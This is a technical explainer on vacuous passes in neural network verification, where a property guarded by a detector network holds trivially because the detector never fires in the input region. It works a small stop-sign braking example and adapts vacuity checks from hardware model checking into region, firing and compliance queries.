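# Vacuous satisfaction of properties whose antecedent is a neural detector

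## What a detector-guarded property says and how it can hold for nothing

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of proving mathematically that systems behave as intended. Testing runs a network on a finite sample of inputs, whereas a verification tool, or verifier, tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, which usually contains infinitely many. Engineers have applied verifiers to networks that give aircraft collision-avoidance advice, to flight controllers for small drones, and to image classifiers that slight pixel changes can fool.

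A proof needs an exact statement to prove, called a property. Some safety properties are conditionals whose "if" part is the output of another neural network. For example: if a network trained to spot stop signs detects one, the network that drives the car must brake. The sign-spotting network is the *detector*, written g, and the driving network is the *controller*, written f. The detector *fires* on an input when its output reaches a fixed threshold τ. With X standing for the region of inputs, a *detector-guarded property* has this form:

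> for every input x in X: if g(x) ≥ τ, then f(x) meets a stated condition.

In logic, the "if" part of a conditional is its antecedent and the "then" part is its consequent, and the conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. So if g stays below τ everywhere in X, the property is true of every controller, including one that drives straight past stop signs. A verifier will correctly prove the property, but the proof gives no information about the controller. This is a *vacuous pass*. The problem is much older than neural network verification, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces its diagnosis to work on hardware and software models in 2001. A stock example, which *LASA* (2025) repeats, is the rule that every request eventually receives a grant, which a system satisfies if nobody ever sends a request.

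### Why a specification would contain a network

For some controllers, engineers can write the antecedent by hand. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a network that takes five measurements about an approaching aircraft (distance, angles, speeds) and picks one of five advisories. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and closing. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) explains that "directly ahead and closing" translates into an interval for each of the five measurements. Anyone can see that those intervals are not empty.

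A camera image offers no such shortcut. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it is not obvious what correctness would mean for a network that classifies pictures of animals. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the example of a stop sign in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. To write "a stop sign is in view" as constraints on pixels, someone would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. Those constraints would already amount to a detection algorithm, so machine learning would be unnecessary.

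Their way out is to let a second network stand for the concept. They call it a specification network; here it is the detector. A property in their language has three parts: a precondition on the inputs, a list of assignments that run each network and store its output, and a postcondition relating inputs and outputs. For the stop sign, with u and v as the images that the two networks receive, it looks like this:

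```
{ u = v }
y ← f(u)  and  z ← g(v)
{ if z = yes, then y = decelerate }
```

The precondition requires both networks to receive the same image. The detector's output appears only in the postcondition, as the antecedent of a conditional. Checking that the precondition is satisfiable therefore cannot catch a vacuous pass, because any image equals itself and the check succeeds even if the detector never fires.

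Detectors can check for things other than road signs. Xie and colleagues also use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which does so badly on inputs unlike its training data. The antecedent becomes "the reconstruction error is at most ε", so the property constrains the controller only on inputs that resemble the training data. If ε is too small, no input satisfies the antecedent. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) face the same difficulty of specifying vision tasks in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, and take their concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

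Xie and colleagues suggest training a detector on different data from the controller's (and preferably with a different architecture), taking one from a public repository, or using one that a regulator supplies. This separation is meant to keep the two networks from sharing the same errors. But if someone else trained the detector, its training data may not have included inputs like those in the region under verification, and then there is no particular reason to expect the detector to fire on them.

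Replacing hand-written intervals with a network therefore makes it harder to check whether any input satisfies the antecedent. Checking whether five intervals contain a point only requires comparing ten numbers, but checking whether g reaches τ somewhere in X is itself a verification problem. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the manual of a specification language for neural networks, states that such problems are NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes infeasibly long in the worst case.

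### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Verifiers do not set out to show directly that a property holds. They look for an input that breaks it. For a detector-guarded property, such an input has to meet three constraints together:

- it lies in X;
- g(x) ≥ τ, so the detector fires;
- f(x) is an output that the property forbids.

If the verifier finds an input like this, it returns it as a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

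One way to run the search is to translate the networks into logical formulas. Xie and colleagues give every neuron a variable and a formula that relates it to the neurons that feed it. Most of the networks use the ReLU function, so each neuron's formula needs only a weighted sum and two cases: the output is the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A constraint solver then receives the formulas for f and g along with the negated property. The solver does not distinguish g, which is part of the specification, from f, which is being tested, so a contradiction in the constraints for either network is enough to end the search.

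The field's shared conventions work the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for these tools, in which a specification file defines a counterexample. A result of "satisfiable" means that the tool found a counterexample and the property fails, while "unsatisfiable" means that none exists, which counts as a proof.

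Until recently, the standard query language, VNN-LIB, allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the detector and controller into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not what runs in deployment. Their new version lets one query declare several networks.

A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier leaves some cases undecided. Many incomplete verifiers rely on bound propagation, which starts from the limits of the input region and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the values in each layer, through to the outputs. These limits are often loose, and when they are too loose to exclude a violation, the verifier can only answer "unknown". Complete verifiers commonly solve this with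 branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces until the limits on each piece are tight enough. Searching for counterexamples with an optimiser can refute a property, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds, as *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes.

The results of the 2026 competition fit the expectation that simple methods find violations fairly well but struggle to rule them out. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs an optimiser and then bound propagation without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Some of that gap is probably due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics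 processor.

None of this protects against a vacuous pass. Even a sound and complete verifier will return one, because the property is true. Tool bugs are a separate problem, and eight of the thirteen tools in the competition's main track had at least one answer marked incorrect or lacking its counterexample.

Call the inputs in X on which the detector fires the *firing set*. A counterexample is an input in the firing set on which the controller's output is forbidden, and "proved" means that no such input exists. This can be true because the controller behaves well wherever the detector fires, which is what the engineer wanted to know, or because the firing set is empty. The verifier reports "proved" in both cases, usually with no further information. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of unsatisfiability as a longer-term goal for the competition, but even such a proof would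 establish only that no counterexample exists, which is also true when the firing set is empty. Xie and colleagues appear to have encountered this problem. In the conference version of *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they attribute one of their successful proofs about traffic signs to a detector that did not detect the sign.

Only a "proved" verdict can be vacuous. A counterexample meets all three constraints, so the detector fires on at least that input. An "unknown" verdict leaves open whether the property holds.

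Many verifiers treat networks as functions of real numbers, but deployed networks compute with rounded, floating-point numbers, so an input that just reaches τ in the verifier's arithmetic may fall just short of it in the car. The competition's organisers therefore run each submitted counterexample through the actual network in a fixed software environment. Anyone relying on a counterexample as evidence that the detector works should do the same.

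### A controller that never brakes

A very small example shows the whole effect, and it is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that some earlier stage of processing has reduced each camera image to two numbers between 0 and 1: the redness x1 of the most prominent object, and its apparent size x2. The detector is

> g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with threshold τ = 0.3.

The first term grows when an object is both red and large. The second takes something away when redness exceeds size, which one can think of as a precaution against tail-lights, small and very red. The controller is

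> f = 0.8 − x2, where f ≤ 0 means "brake".

It ignores colour and brakes for anything of size 0.8 or more. The property is "if a sign is detected, brake".

The region is all objects of size up to 0.4, with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.4]. The controller's output there never drops below 0.4, so the controller never brakes. The detector's output g never exceeds 0. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, the first term of g is zero, and subtracting the second cannot raise the result. If x1 + x2 is more than 1, x1 must be above 0.6 and so larger than x2. Both terms are then active, x1 cancels, and g = 2·x2 − 1, which is at most −0.2. The firing set is therefore empty, and the verifier proves "if a sign is detected, brake" even though the controller does not brake anywhere in the region.

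The verdict here is worse than uninformative about braking. Every output in the region is forbidden, so a single input that made the detector fire would have been a counterexample. The property therefore holds on this region exactly when the detector never fires. A verifier would also prove "if a sign is detected, do not brake".

Simple bound propagation puts x1 + x2 − 1 between −1 and 0.4, so the first term lies between 0 and 0.4. It puts x1 − x2 between −0.4 and 1, so the second term lies between 0 and 1. Combining the largest first term with the smallest second term gives an upper bound of 0.4 on g. That is above the threshold, so an incomplete verifier using only these bounds would return "unknown". The bound is loose because the first term reaches 0.4 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.4, where the second term is 0.6 rather than 0.

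Splitting the range of x1 at 0.6 fixes this. For x1 up to 0.6, the first term is zero, so g is at most 0. For x1 from 0.6 up, the second term is at least 0.2, so g is at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Both bounds are below 0.3, which completes the proof. The proof uses no facts about f, so it would still hold if any other network replaced the controller.

If the region is instead the full unit square, with both numbers running from 0 to 1, and the networks and threshold stay the same, the verifier reports a violation. At the input (0.7, 0.7), g = 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, so the detector fires, but f = 0.1, so the controller does not brake. The same controller satisfied the property on the smaller region only because the detector never fired there.

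A more cautious controller, 0.6 − x2, brakes from size 0.6 upwards. On the unit square, the detector fires only on objects of size 0.65 or more, so this controller brakes whenever the detector fires, and the verifier proves the property. The verifier also returns "proved" for the careless controller on the small region, so someone who reads only the verdicts can't tell the two results apart.

### An empty firing set is not the same as a bad detector

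A detector may never fire in the region, may miss some real signs, or may fire on things that are not signs. These problems affect a proof differently, and different people can find them, though they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a faded stop sign close to the car is represented by the input (0.5, 0.75). The detector outputs 0.25, just under the threshold, and the original controller outputs 0.05, so the car drives on. The property was meant to exclude this accident, but it isn't violated because it places no requirement on inputs where the detector's output is below the threshold. The detector still fires elsewhere in the square, so a proof over the square would not be vacuous, but it would cover fewer signs than the property's English wording suggests.

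A red lorry at (0.9, 0.7) causes the opposite problem. The detector's output is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, the controller gives 0.1, and the verifier returns a counterexample with no stop sign in it. False alarms make the property stricter than intended. They take up engineering time and may lead someone to build a car that brakes for lorries, but they do not weaken a proof, because a controller that brakes on every input that makes the detector fire also brakes on the real signs among those inputs.

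A solver can determine on its own whether the firing set is empty, because whether g reaches τ in X depends only on g, τ and X, all of which are in the query. It can't find missed signs and false alarms this way, because they are mismatches between the detector and the world. Finding them requires an independent source of information about which inputs really are stop signs. No formula can supply that information, which is why the property uses a detector.

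For the same reason, an empty firing set does not show that the detector is at fault. If objects of size 0.4 or less are all too far away to need braking, the detector should not fire on the small region, and the mistake was to verify a braking rule there. If the small region does contain signs that call for braking, the detector misses all of them. The solver returns the same answer in both cases. Finding a firing input also establishes little about signs. A detector that fires only on red lorries has a nonempty firing set, but a proof over that set would not establish what the car does at a stop sign.

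## Turning vacuity into solver queries

Hardware engineers ran into vacuous passes in the 1990s, when they began to use model checking. A model checker is a program that explores every state a circuit design can reach and either confirms that a formula holds or returns a trace, a sequence of steps that violates it. The formulas are written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. When a formula held, most model checkers reported only that, so engineers could not tell a meaningful pass from a vacuous one.

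Beatty and Bryant (1994) first named the problem *antecedent failure* in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*. Under the definition restated in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010), the formula "always, if p then q" has antecedent failure on a design if p is false in every state the design can reach. An empty firing set is the same condition applied to the inputs in a region instead of the reachable states of a circuit.

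Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, who worked on model checking at IBM, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that typically 20% of formulas passed trivially in the first runs on a new hardware design. A trivial pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the assumptions about what signals the design receives). For the formulas that passed non-trivially, their tool produced example traces, and reading those exposed problems in about 10% of cases.

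The IBM figures summarise one group's experience. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* reports a count for 588 formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 formulas that passed, 100 (21%) were vacuous in at least one part. The closeness to IBM's 20% is probably a coincidence, since Purandare and Somenzi used a more thorough test and included more than new designs. Neither figure estimates how often a neural detector will never fire in a region, but both suggest that checking is worthwhile.

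### When a part of a formula matters

Beer and colleagues defined vacuity in a way that a program can test. A subformula is a part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as "the detector fires" or "the car brakes". A subformula *affects* the formula in a model if replacing it with some other formula changes whether the whole formula is true in that model. A formula is *vacuous* in a model if at least one of its subformulas does not affect it.

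If nobody ever sends a request, "every request eventually receives a grant" stays true whatever replaces the grant. Under the definition, the consequent is therefore the part without effect, which can seem wrong because the cause lies in the antecedent.

Applying the definition directly would mean trying infinitely many replacements. Polarity makes this unnecessary. An occurrence of a subformula is *positive* if it stands under an even number of negations and *negative* if it stands under an odd number. "If D, then C" is shorthand for "not D, or C", so D is negative and C is positive. Making a positive part true in more cases can only help the whole formula, so the hardest replacement for it is the constant false. For a negative part, the hardest replacement is true. This gives the replacement theorem:

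If a formula holds in a model, a positive occurrence of a subformula has no effect exactly when the formula still holds with false in its place. The same test applies to a negative occurrence, with true instead of false.

For a conditional, if no replacement makes a difference, then the constants true and false make none either. Conversely, when "if D, then false" holds throughout the model, D is false throughout, so "if D, then R" holds for any R. When "if true, then C" holds throughout, C is true throughout, so "if R, then C" holds for any R.

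An easy mistake is to replace C with true or D with false. The resulting properties, "if D, then true" and "if false, then C", hold for every detector and controller, so a check built on either always reports a vacuous pass.

Beer and colleagues replaced one chosen part of each formula in a restricted class. Kupferman and Vardi later extended the method to richer logics and to all parts of a formula. *LASA* uses their version to vet hardware properties written by language models.

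### From a circuit to an input region

In the simplest case that Beer and colleagues treat, which doesn't involve time, a model is a non-empty set of assignments. Each assignment makes every elementary statement true or false, and a formula holds in the model if it is true under all of them. An input region X has the same structure, because each input x in X determines whether the statements D (g(x) ≥ τ) and C (f(x) meets the stated condition) are true. Every input therefore falls into one of four groups, depending on which of these statements are true.

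| | Controller complies | Controller does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector fires** | shows that the detector can fire | breaks the property |
| **Detector does not fire** | irrelevant to the checks | shows that the controller does not always comply |

Proving the property shows that the top-right group is empty. By the replacement theorem, the pass is non-vacuous exactly when the top-left and bottom-right groups both have members.

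Any pass on a region containing a single input is therefore vacuous, because one input can't be in two groups. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, make the same observation about systems with only one possible run, which can satisfy "p or q" only vacuously. They set those systems aside as uninteresting. The case deserves more attention in neural network verification, since a very small region around one image may come close to containing a single input.

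The replacements now turn into queries. Start with the consequent, which is positive, and put false in its place:

> for every x in X: if g(x) ≥ τ, then false.

A conditional with a false consequent is true only if its antecedent is false, so this simplifies to "for every x in X, g(x) < τ", which does not involve the controller. A verifier tests this with the *firing query*, which searches for an x in X on which the detector fires.

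The antecedent has negative polarity, so the vacuity check replaces it with true. This leaves "for every x in X, f(x) meets the condition", which no longer mentions the detector. In the resulting *compliance query*, the verifier searches for an x in X where the controller's output f(x) violates the condition.

Replacing both the antecedent and the consequent gives "for every x in X, if true, then false". No input satisfies that, so the statement holds only if X is empty. The *region query* therefore searches for any member of X.

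```
region query:      find x with  x in X
firing query:      find x with  x in X  and  g(x) ≥ τ
compliance query:  find x with  x in X  and  f(x) forbidden
```

The region query should come first, because if X is empty, the other two queries have no solution either. X can be empty because a typing error put a lower limit above its upper limit, or because two constraints that look reasonable separately exclude each other. *Vacuity*, a page in the manual for Certora's program verifier, gives the example of a rule that requires both x > y and y > x. By default the tool marks such a rule as verified, and the user has to switch on a separate sanity check to learn that no case satisfies the requirements.

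Existing neural network verifiers can run all of these queries. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the usual form of a query as a network N, constraints P on its input and constraints Q on its output. The verdict is SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable). For the firing query, N is g, P describes X, and Q is a lower limit on one output. Some tools accept only a strict limit, g(x) > τ, so an UNSAT verdict from them doesn't rule out g(x) = τ for some x in X.

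Q normally describes unwanted behaviour, so engineers are used to treating UNSAT as success. For the three queries above, UNSAT is a warning, and a script that counts every UNSAT as a pass will report an empty firing set as a success.

The firing query can also either include f or leave it out. Leaving f out makes the problem smaller, because the translation in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* gives each neuron its own variable and formula. Keeping f and deleting only the constraint on its output is slower, but it can also reveal a contradiction in the encoding of f. A correct encoding never rules out an input, because f produces some output for every input. If a faulty encoding contradicts itself, the original search finds nothing, even if the detector fires on many inputs. In that case, the firing query would return UNSAT with f included but SAT on g alone.

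Hardware engineers rarely have to write such checks themselves, since most industrial model-checking tools include vacuity detection, according to *timed vacuity*, a paper on real-time systems. But *Bounded Loops* reports that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks people place around AI agents.

### Interesting witnesses

If a pass is not vacuous, the same queries produce an example that shows why, which Beer and colleagues call an *interesting witness*. For the rule about requests and grants, it is a trace in which a request occurs and a grant follows. A model checker can find one with its ordinary counterexample search. Replacing the consequent with false turns the rule into the claim that no request ever occurs, and a counterexample to that claim is a trace that contains a request. The original rule holds on every trace of the system, so this trace must also contain the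 grant.

The argument also applies to an input region. Suppose the verifier has proved the property and the firing query returns an input a. Then a is in X and g(a) ≥ τ. Since the property holds for every input in X, f(a) meets the condition. So a is an example of the detector firing and the controller responding correctly.

Suppose the compliance query returns an input b for which f(b) is forbidden. If the detector fired on b, then b would be a counterexample to the property, and the verifier has ruled those out. So the detector does not fire on b.

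Anyone can also test the tools quickly by running f on a and g on b. If f(a) is forbidden or g(b) reaches τ, the proof and the witness contradict each other. Either a tool has a bug, the two runs used different files, or rounding moved an input across a limit.

Looking at a witness can reveal problems that just recording its existence would miss. In 10% of the passes that the vacuity check had found non-trivial, IBM's engineers still discovered a problem when they read an example of the formula holding and noticed the design doing something strange in it.

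### The repaired controller

In the running example, the car brakes when f ≤ 0. The original controller, f = 0.8 − x2, violates the property on the unit square, and the repaired controller, f = 0.6 − x2, satisfies it. The three queries show whether the repaired controller satisfies the property only vacuously.

- **Region query.** The point (0, 0) is in the square, so the region is not empty.
- **Firing query.** The detector fires at (0.7, 0.7), the point that exposed the original controller. As the proof guarantees, the car now brakes there, because f = −0.1.
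- **Compliance query.** At (0, 0), f = 0.6, so the car does not brake. The detector's output there is 0, so the property doesn't require braking.

Both halves of the property therefore affect it. Other combinations of region and controller also get the verdict "proved", but with different answers to the queries.

| Region | Controller | Firing input | Input without braking | Kind of pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
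| unit square | 0.6 − x2 | (0.7, 0.7) | (0, 0) | not vacuous |
| x2 up to 0.4 | 0.8 − x2 | none | (0, 0) | controller has no effect |
| x2 from 0.8 up | 0.8 − x2 | (0.9, 0.9) | none | detector has no effect |
| x2 up to 0.4 | always brakes | none | none | either half is replaceable |

The third row shows that the careless controller can also pass because of the choice of region. It always brakes for objects of size 0.8 or more, so the proof would succeed with any detector.

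In the last row, the property still holds if we replace either the consequent with false or the antecedent with true. It fails if we do both, because the region is not empty. A verdict of "vacuous" does not distinguish these cases. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* proposes finer verdicts for model checking, including mutual vacuity between different subformulas.

The second and fourth rows have the same answer to the firing query, although their controllers differ, because the query does not involve f. An engineer can therefore answer it once, before anyone has trained a controller, and reuse the answer for every controller on the same region.

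### Longer antecedents and repeated detectors

A real property may have a longer antecedent, such as "if the detector fires and the speed is above 30, brake". The firing query must then include both conditions in a single check, because X may contain inputs that satisfy each condition separately but no input that satisfies both. To check whether the speed condition is needed, one replaces only that condition with true and verifies "if the detector fires, brake", which again involves both networks.

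Some conditions are redundant whatever the system does. In "if g(x) ≥ 0.3 and g(x) ≥ 0.8, brake", the limit of 0.3 never matters. Fisman and colleagues call such formulas inherently vacuous, because every system that satisfies them does so vacuously. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the similar example of speed > 100 and speed > 80. A tool that treats these conditions as unrelated true-or-false statements misses the redundancy, so the paper's method first divides the speeds into non-overlapping ranges. A neural network verifier doesn't need this step because it computes with the number g(x).

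The replacement theorem covers one occurrence at a time and extends to several occurrences if they all have the same polarity. It fails for "brake exactly when the detector fires", where the detector occurs once with each polarity. Replacing both occurrences with true requires the car to brake always, and replacing both with false requires it never to brake. A good controller fails both versions. *LASA* quotes the theorem of Kupferman and Vardi as a comparison, under which a subformula has no effect if the formula has the same truth value with true in its place as with false. Using that comparison here would wrongly classify the detector as irrelevant, since both versions are false.

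For properties about one input at a time, the remedy is to call the detector irrelevant only if the property holds both with the detector replaced by true and with it replaced by false. Any replacement is either true or false at each input, so a property that holds in both cases holds under every possible replacement.

Replacing the detector with true or false is not enough to test properties that compare inputs. Engineers often want a detector's verdict to be stable across a small region X, meaning that for any two inputs x and x′ in X, if the detector fires on x, it fires on x′. This property holds trivially if both occurrences of the detector are replaced with true, or both with false. The test would therefore classify the detector as having no effect, even though the property is only about the detector. Replacing one occurrence at a time doesn't help either, because it leaves "the detector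 fires everywhere in X" or "the detector fires nowhere in X". One of these is true whenever the verdict is stable, so the property would be classified as vacuous whenever it holds.

Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss a temporal formula with the same structure, taken from Armoni and colleagues (2003). It holds when, in every state, the next value of p is already fixed. Armoni and colleagues identified further weaknesses in the older definition when a subformula occurs several times. Adding an unrelated component to the system can change the verdict, and so can adding an operator to the logic, even if the formula stays the same. They instead check whether the formula still holds when the subformula is replaced by every possible pattern of true and false. The stability property fails under a pattern that is true on half of X, so the detector correctly counts as mattering.

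Gurfinkel and Chechik found that this definition still gives unstable verdicts in logics that describe branching futures. They require the formula to hold in every system that behaves equivalently, which requires far more computation. For CTL, a widely used temporal logic, the check is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time. But they prove that all these definitions agree if the subformula occurs once, or always with the same polarity, and that two ordinary model-checking runs then suffice. In a plain detector-guarded property, the antecedent and consequent each occur once, so the choice of definition does not affect the firing and compliance queries.

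### When events must follow one another

Some driving rules extend over time, for example "if the detector fires on three consecutive frames, the car brakes within ten frames". Inputs and witnesses for such a property are sequences of images. If the region allows any images in any order, repeating one firing image three times gives a witness. If the property also includes a model of how the scene changes between frames, one firing image may not be enough, because a flickering detector could fire on many single frames but never on three in a row. The firing query then needs three copies of g and the constraints that link the frames.

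*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) studies this situation in model checking under the name *temporal antecedent failure*. Its method gets the vacuity information from the automaton, a kind of state machine, that it builds for the original property, so the check added almost nothing to the running time. The method also produces an explanation of the failure. Deadlines can be vacuous too, and a check for *timed vacuity* examines whether the time limits in a real-time formula affect its truth. If the car in the example always brakes within one frame, the limit of ten is looser than necessary, but this is not a fault.

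### Which vacuous passes deserve a warning

A controller that always brakes satisfies "if the detector fires, brake" vacuously, but it still brakes at stop signs. Ben-David and Kupferman give a similar hardware example in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. A traffic light that turns green in a fixed rotation satisfies "whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green" whether or not any car is there. The vacuity check flags this light even though it works. The formula mentions cars because engineers apply the same standard formulas to many designs, including lights that respond to cars. Ben-David and Kupferman warn that designers who receive too many such alarms stop reading vacuity reports.

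This seems to contradict IBM's finding that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem. Much of the difference probably comes from which parts the tools replaced. Beer and colleagues replaced only one part of each formula, which they had singled out as interesting, while Purandare and Somenzi replaced every elementary statement. On the same formulas, the older method flagged 34 and Purandare and Somenzi's flagged 100.

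Some of the additional reports were not useful. In a model of the dining philosophers, a textbook problem about shared resources, they only revealed a shorter way to write the same rule. Others were valuable. One formula for a floating-point multiplier stated that valid inputs lead to a valid output. Replacing its consequent by false revealed nothing, because valid inputs do occur. Replacing the elementary statements gave 20 vacuous passes out of 24. These exposed an input signal that the environment had left unassigned and an overflow that could corrupt the exponent. They also showed that the multiplier's output was valid in every state, so true could replace the whole antecedent. This is the hardware equivalent of a controller that always complies. Purandare and Somenzi responded by strengthening the formula.

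Ben-David and Kupferman would rank the alarms by probability. They imagine a random, endless run in which each elementary statement is true at each step with probability 1/2. "No request ever occurs" then has probability 0, while "ready signals keep coming" has probability 1. An altered formula that would hardly ever hold by chance gets the more urgent warning. This works for requests and traffic lights but gives little help with a detector-guarded property. "The detector never fires in X" and "the controller always complies in X" both make a claim about every member of an infinite set, so by the same reasoning both would have probability 0. (They mention a refinement for formulas of this "always" type.)

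It is better to separate the two cases by which network the proof does not depend on. If the firing set is empty, the property holds for any controller, whereas if the controller always complies, it holds for any detector, even one that misses half the signs. The second result is stronger than what the engineer set out to prove, since the car also brakes at the signs the detector misses, as long as they are in X. It makes sense to report the stronger statement and then verify a separate property about when the car must not brake. One exception is a condition that no output could violate, such as a steering limit that the network's last layer enforces, because satisfying it gives no information about what the controller learned.

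Proposals for limiting vacuity alarms exclude different cases, but they agree that an antecedent that never holds should be reported. According to Ben-David and Kupferman, Chechik and colleagues count a pass as vacuous only if it depends on the environment alone. If we treat the region and the detector as the environment, a pass counts as vacuous if the detector never fires in the region, but not if the controller always brakes. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues report only temporal antecedent failure, which in their experience always indicates a problem. This is good reason to treat UNSAT on the firing query as a failed verification by default, and UNSAT on the compliance query as a note for the engineer.

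The default needs an exception for large batches. Someone who verifies the same braking rule on thousands of small regions, one around each image in a collection, should expect an empty firing set around every image without a stop sign. Warning about each one would repeat the traffic-light problem. An empty firing set is worth investigating when the image does show a stop sign, or when the detector never fires anywhere in the batch.

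## Choosing the input region

The verification engineer usually receives a detector that is already trained but chooses the input region X, and that choice alone can make the firing set empty. The region should include the situations the antecedent describes and exclude inputs the controller will never receive. This is hard with images, and researchers have tried several kinds of region: a small ball around one image, the whole pixel range, values in a hidden layer, the states a vehicle can reach, and the outputs of an image generator.

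### A sweep over object size

In the running example, whether the detector can fire depends on the input region. Redness x1 runs from 0 to 1, as before, and size x2 runs from 0 to a limit b. The detector never fires for b = 0.4 but does for b = 1. Finding where g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) reaches the threshold of 0.3 shows what happens between these two limits.

- If x1 ≤ x2, the second term is zero, so the detector fires when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.3. Since x1 is no larger than x2, this requires x2 ≥ 0.65.
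- If x1 > x2, then g = 2·x2 − 1 when x1 + x2 is above 1, and g is negative otherwise. The detector fires when x2 ≥ 0.65.

Together, the detector fires exactly when x2 ≥ 0.65 and x1 ≥ 1.3 − x2. At a given size x2, the firing values of x1 run from 1.3 − x2 to 1, a stretch of length x2 − 0.3. Adding up these stretches from 0.65 to b gives the area of the firing set, and dividing by b, the area of the region, gives its share:

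```
area(b)  = ∫ (x2 − 0.3) dx2  from 0.65 to b
         = ((b − 0.3)² − 0.35²) / 2
share(b) = area(b) / b

b = 0.7:  (0.16 − 0.1225) / 2 = 0.01875,   0.01875 / 0.7 = 2.7%
b = 1:    (0.49 − 0.1225) / 2 = 0.18375,   0.18375 / 1   = 18.4%
```

| b | Firing set | Share of region | Careless controller (0.8 − x2) | Repaired controller (0.6 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.65 | empty | none | proved, vacuously | proved, vacuously |
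| 0.65 | a line segment | 0% | violated | proved |
| 0.7 | area 0.01875 | 2.7% | violated | proved |
| 0.8 | area 0.06375 | 8.0% | violated | proved |
| 1 | area 0.18375 | 18.4% | violated | proved |

At b = 0.65 the firing set is the segment from (0.65, 0.65) to (1, 0.65). It has no area, so random samples will practically never land on it. It can still change a verdict, because at (0.8, 0.65) the detector outputs exactly 0.3 and the careless controller does not brake.

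Smaller regions are easier to verify, so an engineer whose proof fails may be tempted to shrink the region until the proof succeeds. With the careless controller, the proof succeeds only when b is below 0.65, where the firing set is empty. The repaired controller passes at every b, so a pass doesn't show whether the firing set is empty.

One firing input is enough to answer the firing query for every region that contains it, and a proof that the detector never fires in a region also holds for every smaller region inside it. Anyone who trims a region after running the query should check that the firing input is still inside.

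### A ball around one image

Most verification of image networks uses a very small region, usually called a ball, which contains one image and every variation that changes each pixel by at most ε. Ladner and colleagues give a ball around a handwritten digit as their example of a competition problem. Balls suit checks of robustness, meaning whether small changes to an image can alter a network's answer.

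Small balls around single images suit detector-guarded properties less well, because each ball tends to lie entirely on one side of the detector's threshold. Around a picture of an empty road, the detector usually never fires, so the property holds vacuously. Around a clear picture of a stop sign, the detector probably fires throughout the ball, so the property amounts to "the controller brakes everywhere in the ball". If a person has labelled the image as a stop sign, it is simpler to leave out the detector and verify braking on the whole ball directly. The result then also covers any variations that the detector would miss.

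A more robust detector makes vacuous passes more common. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman and colleagues (2025) studied how large ε can be before an image's predicted class can change, including for networks trained on German traffic signs. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed images, significantly increased these limits in most cases. After such training, even a fairly wide ball around a sign-free image may contain no input that makes the detector fire.

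A ball is more informative if it contains inputs on both sides of the detector's threshold. On the faded sign at (0.5, 0.75), the detector outputs 0.25. If each coordinate can vary by up to ε, the highest output in the ball is 0.25 + 2ε, so the detector fires somewhere in the ball once ε reaches 0.025. With ε = 0.02, the careless controller passes vacuously. With ε = 0.05, the verifier can return the counterexample (0.55, 0.78), where the detector outputs 0.33 and the car does not brake.

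Even thousands of balls cover only the regions around the collected images. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) point out in *VeriFlow* that such local properties share this weakness with ordinary testing, since both depend on the quality of the data set.

### Every possible image

The opposite choice is to let every pixel take any value. A proof over this region would cover everything a camera could record, but engineers are unlikely to get one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verification over the full pixel range always produced counterexamples, and that experts rejected these images, some of which had no texture at all, because they were so far from anything seen in practice.

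The antecedent can hold for images that do not resemble a digit. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested a digit classifier on the property that whenever it recognises a 7, it does so with high confidence. When the input region included all 10 by 10 greyscale images, the solver returned noise that the classifier labelled as a 7 with low confidence. The same test for 8 also returned noise.

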